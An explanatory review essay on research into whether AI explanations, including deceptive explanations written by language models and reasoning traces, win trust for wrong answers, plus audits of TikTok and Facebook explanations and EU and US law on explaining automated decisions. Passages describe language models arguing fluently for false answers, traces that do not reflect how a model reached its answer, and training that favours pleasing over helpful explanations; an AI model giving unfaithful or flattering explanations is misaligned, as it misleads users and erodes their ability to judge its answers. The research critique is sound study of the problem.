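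Seven of the 40 people given bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 given none. That difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.59 by Fisher's exact test). When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched only 8% of the time on average. The group with explanations had also answered more questions correctly before seeing the AI's predictions (70% compared with 63%), so its members had less reason to change their minds. The study is therefore poor evidence that bogus explanations make people less likely to switch to the AI's answer.

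Some of the explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known. One praised a singer's "emotive delivery", although participants had read that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed this out. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, ten found them at least somewhat plausible and only two said they were not. Others thought the explanations sounded plausible but that the AI had too little information. Participants reported slightly more trust with bogus explanations than without them, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

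### Measuring the surprise

These studies infer from people's answers that an explanation violated their expectations. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) asked people directly whether an AI's output had surprised them, but not whether its explanation had. Its data are from 2022, which is also before most people had used a chatbot.

In the experiment, 218 people read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rated how suitable each one was, from 0% to 100%. An AI also scored each applicant. Three of its scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. About half of the participants saw a bar chart showing how five factors, such as grades and language skills, had supposedly affected each score. When a score was too low, the chart was wrong too. In one case, it showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage,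 although the grade on the CV was above average. The researchers expected such contradictions to help people notice the mistake.

People found the AI's wrong scores more surprising than its accurate ones (an average of 3.36 versus 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also trusted the AI less when its scores were wrong, and their own ratings were further from its scores. In the researchers' statistical model, surprise accounted for all of the effect of accuracy on stated trust and about 43% of its effect on how far people's ratings were from the AI's.

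This supports the idea that violated expectations lower trust, with two reservations. People who disagree with a score will naturally call it unexpected, so surprise and distance from the score may partly measure the same thing. The researchers had also preregistered a different model and made surprise central only later.

The charts didn't work as the researchers had hoped. They made people feel that they understood the AI better, but they didn't make the wrong scores more surprising. People who saw the charts also stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation. When the scores were accurate, the charts made no reliable difference. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be repeated, but it is the opposite of what should happen if people notice that an explanation contradicts the facts.

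The reason may be the effort of checking. People can see at a glance that a box is around some grass instead of a dog. To catch a mistake in the chart, they have to find the grade in the CV, decide whether it is good and compare it with the right bar. The idea of violated expectations probably holds only when people see the contradiction immediately or have a reason to look for it. An experimenter could test this by printing each applicant's grade next to its bar.

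Hunsicker and colleagues suggest instead that people may take the presence of any explanation as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If so, a chart that only repeated the AI's overall score should also keep people close to the wrong scores. The experiment didn't include such a placebo chart, so it can't show whether people believed what was in the charts or were just reassured to see one.

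## Do explanations written by language models win trust for wrong answers?

Explanations written by language models can win trust for wrong answers, but they change how people rate answers more than what people do. In one experiment, people thought the reasons for wrong answers were as good as the reasons for right ones, but most would have accepted the wrong answers even without the reasons. In another, reasoning traces (the text a model produces before its answer) mostly made people accept more right answers. Few of the experiments included placebic explanations, so it is often unclear whether people responded to an explanation's content or just its presence.

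### A reason for either answer

Some older explanations were obviously wrong, such as a box drawn around the background of a photograph instead of the dog. But language models can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one.

Researchers use this ability to prepare their experiments. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to a question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had GPT-3, a much older model, complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because", whatever the facts were.

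A language model's explanation is an argument for an answer, and it may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Training may also favour explanations that people like over ones that help them, because developers adjust their models to fit people's preferences. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that nobody can guarantee a language model's answers are right, however readily it explains them. They cite a study by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), which found that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

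### Questions that most people get wrong

Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations also change which answers people accept. In August 2024, 308 American adults answered eight factual questions with the help of "Theta", an invented language model. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta got four of the eight questions wrong. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could follow the links but were asked not to search the web.

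The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns cover only wrong answers and show how well people thought Theta had justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how many people wrote a follow-up question.

| What Theta gave with its answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated justification (wrong answers) | Asked a follow-up (wrong answers) |
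|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.81 | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 3.90 | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.44 | 25.6% |

When no sources were given, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. The researchers conclude that explanations increase reliance on both. The evidence is good for right answers (p = 0.002) but weaker for wrong ones, where a rough calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 11 points. The researchers' statistical model is more sensitive because it accounts for differences between people and between questions. They report no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. Explanations therefore probably led people to accept a few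 more wrong answers.

When Theta gave no explanation, people accepted its wrong answers more often than its right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. Theta's wrong answer was therefore often the one people would have chosen on their own. This left explanations little room to increase acceptance, and it also means that the 78.2% doesn't measure how many people relied on Theta.

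Explanations had a much larger effect on the ratings. People rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 when Theta explained them, almost the same as the 5.52 for right answers. They were also less than half as likely to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer. This may matter more in practice than the 4.6 points, because asking could have exposed the mistake. But participants had to write the question out and knew they would get no reply, so people in a real conversation may behave differently.

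Sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and somewhat more likely to accept right ones. Participants clicked a link only about a quarter of the time, but the linked pages were real and relevant, so those who clicked could often find the right answer. When Theta also gave an explanation, most of the benefit disappeared, and people accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers. Perhaps they felt less need to check the sources after reading the explanation, though they clicked links only slightly less often.

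### When the AI calls a false headline true

Danry and colleagues had 589 American participants each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), which gave 11,780 observations. After each rating, an AI labelled the headline as true or false, and participants could change their answer. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw an explanation. Some labels were wrong, and the explanations that came with them argued for the false conclusion.

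The table shows the average final ratings, calculated from the coefficients of the published regression.

| Headline and label | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False, labelled true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True, labelled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True, labelled false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Misleading explanations raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones by about 0.25 points more than the wrong label alone did. Danry and colleagues report larger figures, 0.32 and 0.72, but these are interaction terms. The 0.32, for instance, is how much more an explanation raised belief in a false headline when the label was wrong than when it was right.

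The wrong labels had a much larger effect than the explanations. With no explanation, a label of "true" raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a label of "false" lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points. People who saw only these wrong labels still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones. Adding misleading explanations was enough to make people believe the false headlines more.

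The researchers repeated the experiment with trivia statements and another 610 people. A wrong label raised belief in false statements from 2.29 to 3.48, and adding a misleading explanation left it at 3.47. The explanation didn't reliably lower belief in true statements either. People may have fewer opinions about trivia than about the news, so the label may have been enough to persuade them. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for headlines, but they weaken the claim that misleading explanations are persuasive in general.

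According to the paper's title, misleading explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. People changed their ratings of headlines by an average of 0.68 points after reading a misleading explanation and 0.39 points after reading an honest one. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and it isn't a fair test of which kind is more persuasive. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true has little reason to change their rating when the AI honestly calls it true, but can change it a lot when the AI misleadingly calls it false.

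People who did well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers were affected by misleading explanations about as much as others. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a misleading explanation (p = 0.02). The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, and people's ratings of their own knowledge may reflect their confidence more than what they know.

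### Watching the model "think"

Many language models now produce a reasoning trace before they answer. DeepSeek R1 provides its full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary, according to Palod and colleagues. The researchers cite experiments in which traces did not always reflect how the model reached its answer, and others in which models gave correct answers after traces that made no sense. Readers can easily mistake a trace for a record of how the model reached its answer.

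To find out how reasoning traces affect users, researchers recruited people who had finished high school and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged whether eight of DeepSeek R1's answers were correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgment. Half of the answers were wrong.

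There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, another also saw the full traces, and a third saw summaries of the traces. The fourth group read a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for the last two groups.

The researchers' main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it follows from how often people accept each kind:

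false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ (right answers accepted + wrong answers accepted)

People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, so their false trust was 54.2 ÷ (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%. The last column of the table shows how often participants said the text helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Called helpful |
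|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

These figures don't support the paper's main claims. Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust" compared with no explanation, but false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answers. They also write in the abstract that these texts make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but people who saw full traces accepted far more right answers than people who saw none, and about the same share of wrong ones. One-sided explanations fit this claim better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers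 by 3.8 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6.

The differences are also uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, and the researchers report no significance tests. If every judgment were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of traces would be about 2 to 28 points for right answers and −14 to 14 for wrong ones. The true intervals are probably wider because each participant made several judgments. Traces could therefore have noticeably raised or lowered the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

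The problems may also have differed in difficulty. Four of the eight were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random for each participant. The researchers included the fixed problems to compare groups fairly, but report only results that combine both sets.

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants also said whether they could solve each problem. When they said they couldn't, 58.9% of their judgments were right with a full trace, compared with 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did worse with a trace (63.6%) than without one (80.0%). A long trace might distract someone who can already check the answer. But the researchers recruited people unlikely to know the answers, so the last two figures probably rest on few judgments.

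The helpfulness ratings show how far a plausible explanation can be from a faithful one. People most often said that the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but the model that wrote those explanations had received only the problem and R1's answer, with no information about how R1 reached it. People found R1's traces the least helpful, although R1 had at least produced that text on the way to its answer.

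Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful, and judged 55.8% of those answers correctly. They accepted 35.6% of the answers whose traces they rated unhelpful, and judged 66.7% of those correctly. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing traces make people worse at spotting mistakes. However, participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right.

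### Arguments for and against

People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers (46.9%). Palod and colleagues write that this was the only kind of explanation that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But 60.4% of this group's judgments were right, the same as in the group that saw full traces. Both groups also accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by about 21 percentage points.

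The two groups differed mainly in how cautious they were. People who read both sides accepted fewer wrong answers than people who read traces, but also fewer right ones. Caution is more useful when accepting a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a dose of medicine, and when the AI is often wrong.

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, those who saw traces would accept 54 wrong answers and reject 225 right ones. Those who read both sides would accept 47 wrong answers and reject 291 right ones, so they would accept seven fewer wrong answers but reject 66 more right ones. False trust would be about 7% in both groups, because it depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how people judge it. Researchers therefore can't compare false trust between studies in which the AI's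 accuracy differs.

The arguments against an answer may also have worked mainly as a general warning. In the paper's example, R1 had correctly solved a calculus problem. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting to halve a result or mishandling a substitution, but R1 had made none of them. A similar list could accompany almost any solution, so it does little to help readers decide whether this one is right.

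An experimenter could test this by showing another group the one-sided explanation followed by a placebic warning, such as "This answer may be incorrect because the AI may have made a mistake". If the warning reduced acceptance as much as the arguments did, the content of the arguments would not be the cause. A general warning should make people reject right and wrong answers alike, whereas a good objection should mostly make them reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues cite research that fits this concern. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested several ways of discouraging over-reliance on language models and found that these methods reduced over-reliance without making people's reliance more appropriate.

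### Does it matter what the reason says?

None of these three experiments paired a placebic explanation with a wrong answer, which would be the most direct test of whether an empty reason can win trust for a mistake. An older study, *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), comes close. In it, 99 people imagined they were news reporters and judged headlines suggested by GPT-3.5. Some headlines came with the model's reasons, and others with reasons the researchers had told it to make up. One version opened with the placebic statement that the model had reached its conclusion "after thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities".

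When participants rated the responses one at a time, their trust didn't differ significantly between versions (p = 0.60) and averaged close to 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Palod and colleagues describe this as people finding unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones, but Sharma and colleagues report no equivalence test, so they may have missed a difference.

The results changed when participants ranked the responses side by side. They trusted genuine explanations more than made-up ones, and made-up ones more than the placebic introduction. Some said that the claim to have thought long and deeply made the response less trustworthy. Chatbot users can rarely compare responses this way.

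The study also can't show whether an explanation makes people accept a mistake, because no headline was right or wrong. The "genuine" explanations were what the model wrote when asked for its reasons, so they may not have been faithful either.

Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines provides indirect evidence that an explanation's content matters. Some of the misleading explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the label didn't follow from the explanation even if the explanation was true. People believed false headlines that the AI had labelled true about 0.23 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid. (The researchers report 0.35, which is again an interaction term, with p = 0.02.) If people responded only to the form of a reason, the invalid explanations should have worked as well as the valid ones. The researchers found no reliable difference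 for true headlines or for trivia.

However, each headline had only one misleading explanation, so the comparison is also between different headlines, some of which may have been harder to believe. The researchers write that this analysis included only people who saw explanations, but the published table lists all 11,780 observations. If the table is correct, the result includes people who never saw the explanations, and it can't show how much the logic mattered.

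In a similar result, Kim and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers less often with explanations that contradicted themselves than with consistent explanations or none at all. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share only about half. A contradictory explanation still looks like a reason, so people must have noticed what some of these explanations said. But the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

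Truthful content in an explanation can also steer people towards better answers. In the study by Łajewska and Balog, people trusted the better of two responses more in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing explanations and in 165 afterwards. The explanations bluntly described the worse response's weaknesses, for example that it had "no traceable origin" or covered only one aspect of the topic.

Those explanations made it almost explicit which response was better, yet people still didn't choose it in 135 comparisons. Some preferred the other response because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. The study had only 21 participants, six of whom made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the figures depend heavily on a few people. It also had no placebo control, and everyone first judged the responses without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from reading the same two responses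 a second time.

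## Do real products give empty explanations, and does the law accept them?

Some products give empty or false explanations. Researchers found that TikTok's explanations cited comments an account had never made, and that Facebook named one reason for an ad when the advertiser had used several. EU and US law both reject empty reasons for automated credit refusals. But they can't ensure that a specific reason is true, and EU law sets much weaker requirements for social media feeds than for lenders.

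### Comments nobody made

TikTok gives users reasons for some of the videos it recommends. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked these reasons using sockpuppets, automated accounts they controlled. Some accounts didn't engage with the videos, while others liked or shared videos or followed their creators. The researchers could then compare each reason with what the account had done.

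TikTok's explanations always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". This may be true and even new to the user, so it isn't strictly placebic. But it doesn't explain why TikTok chose this video for this person out of all the popular ones.

Other reasons were false. A TikTok account that had never commented on anything received the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. The account's lack of comments made the mistake easy to see, but the figure isn't an error rate for TikTok as a whole. Someone who comments often could get the same reason and find it convincing, even if their comments had nothing to do with the recommendation.

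The audit may also be out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated several older TikTok audits in January and February 2025. They found that one-off results often hold only for a short time, and that measuring differently could completely change the findings. They borrowed some measures from Mousavi and colleagues but studied the recommendations rather than the explanations, so the 34% is still a finding about an earlier version of TikTok.

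They also found a weakness in testing with sockpuppet accounts. Data they requested from TikTok suggested that its software may have ignored the accounts' likes and follows in some tests. This makes it harder to judge a reason such as "you liked similar videos", but a reason that cites comments the accounts never made is still false.

### One reason out of several

Facebook's explanations of ads had a different fault. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) collected 26,000 ads and their explanations from 35 users over five months. The researchers couldn't tell from these ads how often the explanations were wrong, because they didn't know how other advertisers had chosen their audiences. So they bought their own ads, aimed them at the same users, and compared the explanations with the criteria they had set. They completed 96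 of these experiments.

In one case, researchers targeted an ad at people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, and Facebook's explanation mentioned only instant messaging. Facebook showed just one criterion each time. It favoured demographic facts over interests, and interests over behaviour. It also favoured the criterion that applied to the most people, which is usually the least informative one. An advertiser targeting people interested in a rare disease could therefore add an interest in music and get Facebook to show an explanation that mentions only music.

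According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews ads before publishing them. That might protect some users, but it wouldn't make the explanations more complete.

When an advertiser used information from a data broker, a company that sells personal data, Facebook's explanation named the broker but not the information. A user could learn that the data came from Acxiom, but not whether it concerned their income or their home. Facebook also always listed location as a possible reason, even when the researchers had not specified a location.

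Andreou and colleagues accept that an incomplete explanation can be better than a complete one because it is shorter. Ines's informative letter also gave only one reason, but that reason decided her case. Facebook's method, however, could leave out the criterion that best explained why a particular person saw the ad.

### When software picks the audience

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since introduced AI tools that find an audience without detailed instructions from the advertiser. These tools use data such as people's browsing and past responses to ads. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, studied the explanations after this change. In early 2024, they asked 201 Facebook users, in three rounds about a week apart, to share the ads they saw.

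In 2018, Facebook had listed location when the advertiser hadn't used it, but Castleman and Korolova later found that most explanations for local ads didn't mention any targeting specific to the area. Location probably mattered for many of these ads, though they had to infer that from the ads' content because they hadn't placed the ads themselves. For example, a restaurant might have asked Meta to show its ad to adults anywhere in the country, and the software might have learned that only people nearby respond. An explanation that lists the restaurant's choices would be accurate, but it would leave out why the ad reached a particular person.

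The researchers also asked roughly half of the participants to tell Facebook they wanted fewer ads about parenting or weight control, and 74 did so. This did not significantly reduce the number of ads on the topic, although a modest reduction could have gone undetected in a group that small. The explanations didn't show why the ads kept coming, so they were little help to anyone trying to stop the ads, even though Meta presents the explanations as a way to do that.

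### A harmless placeholder?

An audit can show that an explanation is poor, but not why the company made it that way. Some critics, including Adrian Weller, suspect that companies may want to soothe their users. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) compare some explanations to "dark patterns", designs that trick people into acting against their own interests. For instance, a company could hide the real reason in a long text that few people will finish.

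Ehsan and Riedl argue that explanations can also do harm unintentionally. Facebook's designers may have shown the most common criterion because users find very personal ones creepy. If so, they unintentionally gave advertisers a way to hide a sensitive criterion. The designers' intentions matter when deciding whom to blame, but they don't make a useless explanation any more helpful to the user.

Placebic texts at least make no false claims, and the teams that tested them, Eiband's and Shymanski's, suggest they could legitimately serve as harmless placeholders or be used when little is at stake.

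An empty explanation could do harm by raising people's trust without giving them a good reason for it, as the diet app's texts seem to have done. If it also discourages follow-up questions, as a chatbot's fuller explanations did, it could stop a user from asking for the real reason.

It is also hard to tell when little is at stake. One recommended video hardly matters, but an app that recommends hundreds a week can influence what somebody knows about an election. Instead of an empty explanation, a company with no reason to give could write "We can't tell you why the app chose this". Users would then know that a reason is missing, and the message would take up the same space on the screen.

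### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had rated her as too great a risk in an automated assessment.

CK asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's GDPR entitles people to. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", which explained almost nothing. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit, although the phone company had just refused her for poor credit.

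An Austrian court found in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. When CK tried to enforce that decision, another court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to CK for each factor, and the scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers. That court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law requires.

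The judges ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. An empty sentence can't meet this standard, and neither can a plausible reason that the system didn't use. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, because most people couldn't use either to challenge the decision. The judges also rejected a system's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it.

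They suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed with different data. Ines's informative letter does this by stating the bank's limit.

A firm can't refuse to explain just by citing a trade secret. It must give a court or data protection authority the information it considers secret, and that body then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list.

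### What an American lender must write

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The regulation explicitly rejects some empty reasons, such as that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

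The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter could tell Ines that her debts were too high for her income without mentioning the 48% or the 40%, so she would know what to change but not by how much. These duties also apply to lenders that use AI. Because they come from the regulation itself, they apply whether or not a regulator keeps its guidance on AI.

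### A right with an uncertain starting date

The GDPR right in CK's case covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer makes a real decision after looking at the software's score, the applicant may not be able to use that right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when someone bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including, according to the National Law Review, those used for employment, education and credit assessment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

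Ines would learn from "The algorithm assessed your application" that the system had a role, but not what that role was or any of the main elements of the decision.

The amended AI Act doesn't settle when people can start using this right. Article 113 sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate date. But in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

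If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules start, the amended act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. A private bank that keeps its present software largely unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

The GDPR right already applies. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation after the AI amendments became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

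### What platforms owe their users

Social media companies in the EU must also follow the Digital Services Act, which has different rules for ads, recommendations and removed posts. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes the rules for ads and recommendations, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes those for removed posts.

| What the platform does | What it must explain | Does the explanation concern the individual case? |
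|---|---|---|
| Shows an ad (Article 26) | The main criteria that determined who would see the ad | Yes |
| Recommends content (Article 27) | The main criteria that the recommendation system uses | No, a general description is enough |
| Restricts a post or account (Article 17) | The facts, the rule and why it applies, whether automated means were used, and how to appeal | Yes |

Article 17, the strictest of these rules, applies when a platform takes something away from a user. A news website that deleted a comment and gave only a placebic reason, as in the experiment on human and AI moderators, would violate it. TikTok's reasons for individual videos appear to go beyond what Article 27 requires. The company could meet that article's transparency requirement with a general description in its terms and conditions, which few users are likely to read.

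The act also requires large platforms to have independent audits, but an auditor can confirm that a platform displays an explanation without finding out whether it is true or whether anybody understands it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the published reports and found that those for Facebook and Instagram used nearly identical methods and reached nearly identical conclusions, although the platforms have different users. The audits also overlooked how people experience the controls over their recommendations.

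### Specific but false

A duty to give specific reasons makes a placebic letter illegal, but a misleading one could still look lawful. The letter that gave Ines's short time in her job as the reason would be specific, concise and easy to understand. It would break the rule that the reason must be the one the bank used, but she couldn't know that. CK had an unusual advantage, because a score showing very good credit can't explain a refusal for bad credit.

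Someone with access to the system could test the reason given in the letter by changing the length of employment and checking whether the decision changes. An individual applicant can't do this, which is why it matters that courts and authorities can demand protected information.

Even a true explanation can be selective. Suppose the bank's software also counted Ines's district against her, so that she could have got the loan either by reducing her debts or by living somewhere else. The bank could truthfully tell her about the debts and leave out the district, which she might have challenged as discrimination. The Court of Justice requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their personal data the system used, so a letter that left out the district would probably fall short, but again somebody would have to discover the omission.

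The law also depends on people who are willing to pursue a complaint. When the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, CK was still trying to get her explanation, more than five years after the Austrian court decided in her favour.
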